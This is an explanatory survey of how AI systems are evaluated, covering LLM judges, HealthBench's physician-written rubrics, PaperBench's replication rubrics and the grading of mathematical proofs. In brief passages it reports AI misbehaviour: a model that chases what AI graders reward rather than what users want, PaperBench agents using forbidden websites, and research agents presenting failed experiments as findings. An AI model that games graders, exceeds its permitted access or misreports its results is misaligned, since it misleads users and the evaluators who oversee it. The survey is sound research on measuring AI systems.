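Using judges from several companies should reduce self-preference, but it doesn't help with habits that all the judges share. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The judges shared a checklist for each task but had no reference answers. They ranked the models almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual outputs correlated at only 0.72.

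One output was an investor pitch for a Chinese tutoring company that forecast 300% annual growth. All three judges scored it above 9 out of 10, and none mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of school pupils in 2021. Song and colleagues then had each judge write down background information on the subject before scoring. Claude's score fell from 9.3 to 6.5 and GPT-5.1's fell to 3.7, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9. It seems that at least two of the judges could have drawn on information about the ban the first time but did not, much as GPT-4 had failed to use its mathematics.

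It is less clear how general this is. On DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the new procedure lowered the average correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43, and Song and colleagues conclude that the earlier agreement had rested largely on polish and confident tone. But the procedure also had judges write their own scoring criteria, which can reduce agreement by itself. Song and colleagues also found that judges agreed less about better models. This may be partly a statistical effect, because scores for uniformly good work fall in a narrow range, which lowers correlations.

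The evidence from mathematics is firmer because the answers can be checked. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2025) found that judges tended to favor answers from stronger models even when those answers were wrong. Simple text features, such as parts of speech, were enough to predict 70–75% of the judges' verdicts.

Developers can also train a model toward what judges like. When Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Much of the MT-Bench gain was real progress in holding a conversation, but little of it was new knowledge. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave his impression, rather than a measurement, that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what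 the user wanted.

### When checking is easier than producing

Defenders of reference-free judging can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that recognizing a good answer can be easier than producing one. One MT-Bench question asks for a value of x that makes 4x³ − 9x − 14 equal to zero. Solving a cubic equation takes some work, but a judge can test the answer x = 2 by substitution without solving the equation itself: 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. The check is still incomplete, because substitution doesn't show that 2 is the only solution.

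The reply is strongest when the answer can be checked against the task, as with an equation or an instruction to start every sentence with A. It also holds when the judge has something the system lacked, such as the source document or more time, and when one answer is plainly worse than the other. Mathematical proofs are an intermediate case because the steps are written out, but the judge still has to notice if one is missing.

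For questions that depend on specialist knowledge, *No Free Labels* gives a rough measure of how much easier it is for a judge to recognize a right answer than to produce one. In its pairwise test, each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. On questions that the judge had answered wrongly itself, kappa without a reference was 0.39 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.30 for GPT-4o and −0.08 for Phi-4, so the first two could recognize some right answers that they had failed to produce. With a human-written reference, all three judges reached 0.75 to 0.92, so recognition had compensated for only part of the knowledge they lacked. Newer judges that reason at length may well compensate for more of it.

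Research proposals are a harder case, because much of a proposal's value becomes clear only after someone carries it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%. Keeping only the revised scores that researchers were strongly confident in raised it to 68%. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points, and the estimated agreement on these is 77%.

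The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favorite 60% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, and the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Nearly all the other models were statistically close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were at the frontier on general benchmarks for AI agents. There were too few pairs to tell much about which model judges best. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

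These results have some weaknesses. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers in *TASTE* spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used little reasoning and no web search. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how directly each one answered it. The researchers' preferences also serve as the gold answers, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever they were wrong.

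Models can nevertheless do well at research when they see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score. It could revise its plans after each experiment, whereas a judge comparing two untried proposals has no results to learn from.

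## HealthBench: criteria written by physicians

A rubric can give a judge knowledge it might otherwise lack, without giving it a reference answer. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses rubrics written by physicians to grade answers to health questions.

### How the points work

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each ending with a message that the system under test must answer. The users include members of the public and health workers. OpenAI produced the conversations through synthetic generation and adversarial testing by people, and selected them for difficulty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A group of 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the answers. The median is 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus*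 (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a similar Chinese benchmark.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with positive points for things the answer should do and negative points for faults. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many. At least two physicians validated these criteria, which cover common matters such as when to send someone to emergency care.

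An answer's score is

(points for criteria met − points for faults present) / (total positive points available).

In an invented example, someone who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is a good choice for back pain.

| Criterion | Points | This answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding | +10 | Met |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +6 | Not met |
| Asks what other medicines the user takes | +4 | Met |
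| Tells the user to stop the blood thinner | −8 | Fault present |

The score is (10 + 4 − 8)/20 = 0.30.

Two good answers can get the same score even if they differ in wording, order and emphasis. A criterion can also allow several options, as the second one here does by accepting any safer painkiller, whereas a gold answer would probably name one. Mistakes in the standard also distort the score less. If the +6 criterion is wrong and a flawless answer would not meet it, that answer still scores 14/20 = 0.70, while a wrong gold answer would have given it zero.

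### Physicians' answers under physicians' criteria

A rubric can be used to score experts too, whereas a gold answer gives its author full marks by definition and nobody can do better. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes how OpenAI compared physicians with its models. Physicians who wrote answers without help scored lowest. Those who edited answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved them, but by April 2025 physicians no longer improved on the answers of the newest models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

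OpenAI notes that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions, so the comparison may favor the models. For HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) gave physicians who specialized in the relevant field unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, still outscored them, so a shortage of time or reference material can't fully explain the gap.

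Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (October 2026) found further evidence of this in *Rubricon*, a method for generating rubrics with a language model. They considered using HealthBench's physician-written answers as model answers, but treated them only as examples because they do not score highly on the benchmark's own rubrics.

The Rubricon paper gives no figure, but Zheng and colleagues do for their Chinese benchmark, which has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians marked the answers, which met 2,904 of 8,550 criteria, or 34%. Eleven language models met 40–52% of the criteria on the full benchmark.

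The comparison isn't exact, since different graders marked the two sets of answers, but two features of the design put the models at a disadvantage. GPT-5.1, which graded the models' answers, was stricter than the physicians. On one shared set of answers, it marked 37% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%. Zheng and colleagues had also removed the cases on which three earlier models scored above 50%. On the other hand, 80 of the 135 physicians in the pool that wrote and marked answers were residents, still in training.

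One reason physicians do badly on criteria written by physicians is that different people wrote the criteria and the answers in the Chinese benchmark. Two experts seldom choose the same points, as the Pyramid studies of summaries found. Writing criteria is also a different task from writing an answer. Someone drafting criteria can consider one requirement at a time and keep adding to the list, while someone writing an answer has to decide what the reader needs, put it in order and stop. A doctor may list "says when to come back if the fever lasts" as a criterion and then leave it out of a short reply.

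Perhaps physicians can recognize a more complete answer than they usually write, so a rubric captures knowledge that their own answers would miss. Or perhaps the criteria reward thoroughness that patients don't need. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) offers some outside evidence for the first explanation, citing earlier research in which physicians preferred language models' answers to clinicians' on most measures. The second explanation probably also accounts for part of the gap, because longer answers earn more points on HealthBench.

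Under either explanation, a system's score is now limited by what physicians thought to include in the criteria, and no longer by the quality of a physician's own answer. If an answer meets every criterion and also points out a rare drug interaction that none of the physicians had considered, it gets the same score as an otherwise identical answer that omits the interaction.

### Where physicians disagree

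To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians decide whether answers met the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Most cases (94%) had exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

That is a high rate for yes-or-no questions. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people guessing "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on about 35% of the criteria. The corresponding kappa is roughly 0.36.

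Borgohain and Mariathas then examined why judgments differ. The criterion accounts for 15.8% of the variance, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The physician accounts for only 2.4%, so few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. The other 81.8% depends on the particular case.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers, where both physicians agreed that one answer met a criterion and another did not. A rough calculation from the published figures can separate the two. With yes-or-no judgments, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 60% of it and real differences between answers make up a little over 20%.

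Even so, the disagreement is hard to trace to anything a benchmark's designers could easily change. The criterion being judged explains only 4–7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed significantly.

Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. Some of this pattern is automatic, because a split vote by itself makes an answer look borderline. The pattern weakened but did not disappear when Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality without using the vote in question.

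The most useful result concerns uncertainty. Physicians had separately labeled some of the conversations by whether anything in them was uncertain, and why.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Missing context multiplied the odds of disagreement among physicians by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. If a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's weight, physicians have to decide whether a good answer should ask for the weight, assume one or cover several possibilities. When medical knowledge itself is uncertain, they may find it easier to agree that the answer should say so. Designers could reduce disagreement by adding the missing details, but the test would be less realistic because people often leave out important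 details. The improvement would also be limited, because the labels for missing context and medical uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

These disputes also make it hard to assess the judge. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians on macro F1, which weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and is 1 for perfect agreement. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the conversation's theme, so the judge agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. When two physicians disagree, any judge must contradict one of them, so even an ideal judge could match only about 89% of individual judgments. In those cases, it is unclear whether a mismatch is a verdict error by the judge or a specification error in a criterion that two competent readers understand differently.

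### Criteria without citations

Physicians can also agree on a criterion that is wrong. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that HealthBench does not formally link its criteria to the medical evidence. Physicians wrote and weighted the criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. A reader who doubts that a warning deserves 8 points has no source to check.

Their own benchmark takes its criteria from a US guideline on non-small cell lung cancer and the research found by tracing its citations up to three steps back. A language model searches this material, prioritizing guidelines and systematic reviews over single studies, and records a source for each criterion. The published sample has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria.

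The best reply to the objection is that guidelines don't cover much of what HealthBench tests. They may give the right drug for a stage of cancer, but they are less help with whether to ask a worried user another question before answering, or how to explain a risk in plain words. Guidelines also come from expert panels, can go out of date and differ between countries, so a rubric based on one guideline would repeat its mistakes. The disagreement data support this reply a little. If a lack of firm evidence were the main cause of disputes, physicians should have disagreed more where the medicine was uncertain, and they didn't.

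The reply works less well for criteria that state a medical fact, such as a maximum dose. Citations for these would be fairly easy to add and would let others check them. The reply also doesn't explain the weights, though GAPS has to choose weights too.

Unlike HealthBench, GAPS gives a score of zero to any answer that contains a critical error, such as recommending a drug that the patient must not take, whatever else the answer gets right. In the blood-thinner example, HealthBench's formula gives 0.30 to an answer that tells a patient to stop taking a medicine that may be preventing a stroke. GAPS would score that answer zero if the rubric classed the advice as a critical error.

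### Making up for omissions

HealthBench's formula lets points earned on one criterion make up for points missed on another. An answer that gives only the bleeding warning scores 10/20, the same as an answer that omits the warning but suggests a safer painkiller and asks about other medicines. Most physicians would surely consider the second answer worse.

The Chinese benchmark limits this kind of trading with a threshold. Each case has 30 equally weighted criteria, and an answer that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit. An answer that meets s criteria, with s at least 10, scores (s − 9)/21, so meeting 10 earns 4.8% and meeting 15 earns 28.6%. GPT-5.2, the best of the eleven models, met 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored 32.9% under this rule.

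Zheng and colleagues wanted to stop answers from earning points for general virtues, such as a polite tone or a standard disclaimer, while missing the medical substance. They had some reason for concern, since the models met 60% of the general criteria but only 39% of the case-specific ones. However, hardly any answers passed the threshold on general points alone. The rule lowers the scores and shows how often answers fall short, but the eleven models rank in the same order as under the simple average.

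The threshold of 10 is also debatable. Zheng and colleagues based it on the physicians' answers, which met 10.2 criteria on average. But the median was 9, so at least half of those answers would have received no credit. The threshold also weights all criteria equally, so an answer can pass while missing a crucial emergency warning. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

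### Longer answers and recent scores

Most criteria reward something the answer includes, so a system can raise its score by mentioning every possibility, even if three sentences would serve the reader better. Negative criteria discourage this padding only if a physician has listed it as a fault.

For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores adjusted for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On HealthBench, each additional 500 characters costs 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. The system card gives these results, with length as the average number of characters per answer on HealthBench:

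| Model | Length | HealthBench, unadjusted | HealthBench, adjusted | HealthBench Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 64.7 |

GPT-5.6 Terra scores 1.8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra before the length adjustment and 1.3 points lower after it. The size of the penalty affects the ranking, but the 2,000-character starting point doesn't, because moving it would shift every model's score equally. The adjustment is also crude, because it penalizes a necessary safety warning as much per character as a repeated disclaimer.

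Answer length seems to matter less in the Chinese benchmark. Its correlation with the score was only 0.06 across all answers, but rose to 0.21 after Zheng and colleagues controlled for the model and the case. Even a modest effect can change which model ranks first when the leading models are a point or two apart.

HealthBench scores rose quickly at first. In 2025, OpenAI reported scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for o3, not adjusted for answer length. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.0 and o3 scored 31.6. Progress has since slowed. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 unadjusted, below o3's score from the year before, though the test settings may have differed and o3 may have written longer answers. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2 unadjusted and 36.6 adjusted for length.

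OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for frontier models, where better answers no longer reliably earn higher scores. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because gains on that benchmark have predicted gains on its other internal tests much better. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by 12.9 points on HealthBench Professional but only 1.8 on HealthBench, which suggests that the older rubrics now leave much less room for higher scores.

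It is less clear why the scores have leveled off so far below 100. Disagreement among physicians is an obvious possible cause, but the published judgments cover only the 34 consensus criteria. The recent models all score about 95 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only those criteria, so most of the missing points must come from the tens of thousands of criteria written for single conversations. The published judgments don't show how many of those a second physician would endorse.

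## PaperBench: rubrics written with the papers' authors

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether AI systems can reproduce published experiments. One author of each paper helped write its rubric, whereas HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria for conversations they had taken no part in. An author knows details of the work that no outsider could, but is also likely to believe the published results are right.

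### Rebuilding a paper from scratch

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers chosen for special presentation at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. An agent, an AI system that can write and run code by itself, receives one of the papers and has to rebuild its experiments. It can browse the web, but it can't use the authors' code and doesn't see the rubric. It submits its code with a script that runs everything.

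The evaluators copy the submission to a fresh machine, run the script and grade what comes out. This second run helps separate real results from numbers that the agent typed into a file. In 646 runs, the evaluators found 10 cases of agents using forbidden websites and scored those runs zero.

### A tree of 8,316 leaves

Each rubric is a tree whose top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. The branches divide this into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge marks each of these smallest requirements, called leaves, as passed or failed. There are three kinds of leaves. The examples below seem to come from the rubric for a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget when developers retrain it.

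| Kind of leaf | Example | Number in all 20 rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code generates a certain model's predictions on a certain test set and scores them as the paper describes | 3,674 |
| Execution | The code that tests one version of the method has run on every setup in the paper and recorded the scores | 4,076 |
| Result match | The scores show that removing one term from the method makes it worse in every setup | 566 |

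Result-match leaves could define a successful replication on their own. Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds to give some credit to agents that get only partway. Only about 7% of the leaves compare results with the paper's, but their share of the score may be quite different because every part of the tree is weighted by importance. The raw counts are also a poor guide to importance because one paper, on neural networks trained with physics equations, accounts for 1,815 of the execution leaves.

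Scores pass up the tree as weighted averages. Suppose a rubric has two branches. Branch A, with weight 3, covers the main experiment and has three leaves: the code is written (weight 1), it runs (weight 1) and the result matches (weight 2). Branch B, with weight 1, has a single leaf. An agent writes and runs the main experiment but gets a different result from the paper's, and it passes branch B. Branch A scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and the total is

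(3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.625.

The result leaf has half the weight in branch A, which has three quarters of the weight in the whole tree. Failing it therefore lowers the tree's score by 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The benchmark score is the plain average over the 20 papers, so a rubric with 1,963 leaves counts the same as one with 69.

### What the authors contributed

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and their colleagues reviewed it over several rounds. One of the paper's authors then checked it, often over several more rounds. The process took weeks per paper. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. They also tried having language models write the rubrics, but models such as o1 couldn't produce a reliable one from start to finish.

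The authors also clarified points that their papers had left vague, in an addendum that the agent receives with the paper. Without it, an agent might have to guess a setting that the authors forgot to mention, and would fail some leaves if it guessed wrong. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed most when context was missing, so the addendum is probably a real improvement.

The weights are harder to defend, since they depend on what one author and a few engineers consider important. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of each rubric would be "no less valid". The same submission could get different scores under two such versions, even if neither contained a mistake.

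### Testing the judge

A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission, so a language model acts as the judge. For each leaf, the judge receives the paper, the requirement and the relevant files from the submission. If the files are too long, it ranks them by relevance and reads only the top ones.

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared several models' marks with their own. They used the F1 score to measure agreement, as in the test of HealthBench's judge. Random marking scored 0.49.

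| Judge | F1 | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge because it did almost as well as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. PaperBench estimates that a human grader would cost about $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

o3-mini's accuracy was also 83%, so it marked about one leaf in six wrongly. If it failed good work and passed bad work equally often, a perfect submission would score about 83% and a worthless one about 17%. The real pattern must be different, because the weakest agent scored only 2.6% under this judge, which leaves little room for undeserved passes on poor work. It's less clear how the judge would treat a nearly perfect submission, since no agent had produced one.

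The judge did best on result-match leaves, with an F1 of 0.94, and worst on code-development leaves, with 0.72. This makes sense, because comparing a table of numbers with a stated finding is easier than deciding whether unfamiliar code is correct. The judge is therefore most reliable at checking whether a replication matches the published result, so if that result is wrong, it may mark down a replication that is right.

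Some of the judge's apparent errors may be matters of opinion, as with HealthBench. This is most likely on the code-development leaves, where two human graders would probably differ most.

### The code-only version

Starace and colleagues put the cost of running o1 on all 20 papers at about $8,000, before grading. To lower the cost, they also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the second run and grades only the code-development leaves. Grading a submission then costs about $10.

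The cheaper, code-only version is a poor substitute for the full one. For o1, the correlation between the two scores was 0.48, so the code-only score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the full score. Code can look right and still crash, or run and give the wrong result. The code-only version also depends entirely on the leaves that the judge marks least reliably.

Most of the very high PaperBench scores come from this version. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Qwen published scores of 80–93% for four leading models. The best comparison is o1's code-only score of 43.4%, but it is rough because Qwen used a different judge (Claude Opus 4.6) and gave the agents different instructions.

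Recent scores on the full version are much lower. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) included three PaperBench papers in *AgentTime*, a study of whether agents can work for a requested length of time.

| Version and date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full, 20 papers, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% |
| | o1 | 13.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 4.1% |
| Full, 3 papers, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 40.1% |
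| | Fable 5.1 | 35.1% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.8% |
| Code-only, 2025 | o1 | 43.4% |
| Code-only, August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
| | Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.5% on one version and 31.8% on the other. Much of that gap may come from the time allowed. Qwen gave agents up to 12 hours per paper, while Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them to work for between 5 minutes and 3.3 hours and averaged the scores. GPT-6 Astra's figure comes from only four of nine planned runs. The October scores are probably well below what these models could achieve with more time, so they don't show how high scores on the benchmark can go. The code-only scores suggest that models have little room left to improve on the cheaper version.

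Scores depend on the agent's instructions too. In 2025, Starace and colleagues also tried an agent that couldn't stop early and had to work one step at a time. o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, which put o1 ahead. OpenAI later used only 10 of the 20 papers when it tested GPT-5.2-Codex, its best model on PaperBench at the time, so even scores on the full version may not be comparable.

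### How people did

Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers. They worked part-time and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with enough data, these attempts scored 41.4% on average after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

o1 was ahead at first, since it wrote a lot of code in the first hour while the people were presumably still reading. It then made little further progress, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison favors the people somewhat, because it uses the best of their three attempts at each paper but the average of o1's runs.

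GPT-6 Astra's 40.1% can't be compared directly with the human score, even though the two are close, because the time limits and judges differ and the papers may too. The human score measures how far capable people got in 48 hours. They might have passed many more leaves with another month, so their score isn't a ceiling.

### The published result as a gold answer

An agent can organize its code however it likes and still pass every leaf, so PaperBench accepts far more variety in how code is organized than a comparison with the authors' code would. But many leaves specify details of the method. One requires the agent to sort rewards into 32 bins by a particular formula, so an agent that found a better way to represent rewards could lose the point.

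The result-match leaves are even stricter. There may be many ways to write the experiment, but its result must match the published finding, so each of these leaves contains a small gold answer.

Suppose the published result in the earlier example came from a bug. A careful agent that implements the method correctly gets a different result and scores 0.625, the same score it would get if it had botched the experiment. An agent that happens to reproduce the bug scores 1. The careful agent can explain the discrepancy in its notes, which the judge reads, but the leaf still requires the published finding. As in HealthBench, a flawless system loses only the faulty criterion's share of the points, but here that share is more than a third.

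An agent that does better than the paper has a similar problem. If it reproduces the method and then finds a change that doubles the improvement, no leaf gives points for it. If it uses the better method instead of the published one, it may lose points.

It's hard to say how often this happens. Starace and colleagues didn't expect the authors' own code to score 100%, partly because of a formality: it lacks the script that PaperBench requires. But they also found that the code was often incomplete or contained bugs. Such bugs make it less safe to assume that a correct implementation will always match the paper, though they don't prove that the published result is wrong, since the authors may have used another version or the bugs may be harmless.

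Involving the authors helps less with mistakes in a paper's results than with vague instructions. They know which settings they used, but they would presumably have corrected any mistake they noticed before publication. An independent team that had tried to reproduce the paper would be better placed to catch mistakes the authors missed.

### Replication and discovery

A defender of PaperBench can reply that it measures replication, not discovery. An agent that swaps in a better method hasn't replicated the paper, however useful its work may be. I think this answers the complaint about better methods, because the requirement to follow the published method is a deliberate choice about what to measure.

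If an agent follows a paper's method faithfully and gets a different result, PaperBench gives it credit for the code and the run but not for what it found. This grading is less convincing when the paper is wrong, because scientists repeat experiments partly to find out whether the results hold up, and the agent has done that.

Two later projects deal with parts of this problem. In *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) built 93 replication tasks in fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. For each task, an expert identifies valid alternative methods, writes a private solution and reruns it from a clean copy before the task enters the benchmark. The rerun should reveal whether the published finding can't be regenerated before any agent loses points for it. The experts also grade deliberately invalid solutions to check that the rubric rejects them.

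This makes the target more trustworthy, but it is still the published claim. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% of the points on average and scored above 90% on only 14% of the tasks. It did better at building the scientific model (73%) than at showing that its results supported the paper's claim (53%). An expert has already produced a working solution for every task, so the agents' own failures probably account for most of the missing points.

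In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rubrics for reproducing single figures from papers. They hid the figure from the model so that the rubric would focus on the scientific claim rather than exact values. The judge sees the figure and averages scores for five qualities: resemblance to the figure, support for the claim, a faithful experiment, good use of computing time and scientific integrity. An agent that runs a sound experiment and honestly reports a different result can still do well on the last three, but it could lose up to two fifths of the total score on the first two, even if the paper is wrong.

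### Questions with no published answer

Evaluators can also do without a published gold answer by asking questions whose answers are not yet public. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two papers that were under review and not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and extra computing power to write a paper on each question. The original papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a top conference.

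They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Their judgment was much worse, as they tested promising ideas on small or hand-picked datasets, gave them up within hours and presented the failures as findings. One agent concluded that no signal of a certain kind could work because a few had failed, which a reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems.

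These agents might have scored higher on PaperBench, because most of its rubric leaves check writing and running the code. Choosing which experiments to run is a different skill, and in PaperBench the paper already specifies most of them.

The authors' grades could also reward findings that a rubric based on the original paper might well have left out. For example, one agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly, which Kirgis and colleagues considered potentially interesting.

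In exchange, the score depends on a few people's opinions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective ground truth, and that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and might prefer their own approach to the question. I doubt these limitations explain the rejections. Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, and their main complaints were about weak evidence and unclear writing. AI reviewers that the agents consulted had raised many of the same points.

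The bias could matter more for a better paper. If an agent answered the question well by a route the authors had tried and abandoned, or contradicted their main finding, the authors might be the best people to recognize the paper's value or the hardest to persuade. Two clear rejections aren't enough to tell which. Better evidence would be slow to collect, because each grade takes days of work by people who have spent months on the same question.

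## Mathematical proofs: marking schemes, model solutions and formal checking

The researchers who reviewed the AI-written papers had to rely on their own judgment. Mathematics has a firmer standard, because a proof is valid if every step follows from what came before. Evaluators have also tried nearly every grading method on proofs, so the methods can be compared fairly directly.

Matching final answers doesn't work for most proof problems, since the question already contains the conclusion ("Prove that ..."). At competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), people mark each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme, a rubric that assigns points to the steps of an expected proof.

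### How a good proof can score zero

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive integer n. The model solution uses induction, showing that the claim is true for n = 1 and that whenever it is true for n, it is also true for n + 1. The marking scheme follows the same steps.

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Shows that the claim holds for n = 1 | 1 |
| Shows that going from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1) | 3 |
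| Explains why 3n(n + 1) is divisible by 6 | 3 |

One student instead writes n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1). Of any three consecutive integers, one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, so the product is divisible by 6. This proof is complete and shorter than the model solution, but a grader who awards only the listed points gives it zero.

A sensible grader would ignore the scheme and give 7. Incomplete proofs are harder to grade. If another student finds the same factors and shows that the product is divisible by 3, but forgets to show that it is divisible by 2, the work deserves some credit, but the scheme doesn't specify how much.

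Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that olympiad marking schemes usually cover the one or two most common approaches, and that solutions rarely fall completely outside them. That experience comes from human competitors, and AI systems may depart further from the usual approaches.

### What helps a judge

The most direct comparison comes from Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They collected 145 problems from six competitions and had three models each write a proof for every problem, for a total of 435 proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the marking schemes from the problems' model solutions. Five experts with competition experience graded the proofs. When two or more graded the same proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

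Six models then graded the proofs with different materials. The table gives the average distance between the judge's mark and the experts' mark, in points out of 7.

| Judge | Nothing | Model solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
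| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the model solution did. Five of the six did slightly worse when given both than when given the scheme alone, though the margins of error overlap.

Judges with no materials erred mainly by scoring weak proofs too high. On proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3 gave about 1.7 points too many. A weak proof may contain many true statements that lead nowhere, and a judge that doesn't know what a full solution requires can't easily tell how much of it the proof has achieved. The materials did not eliminate self-preference. Even with both, Gemini on average gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many and DeepSeek-R1's 0.45 too many, while scoring o3's slightly too low.

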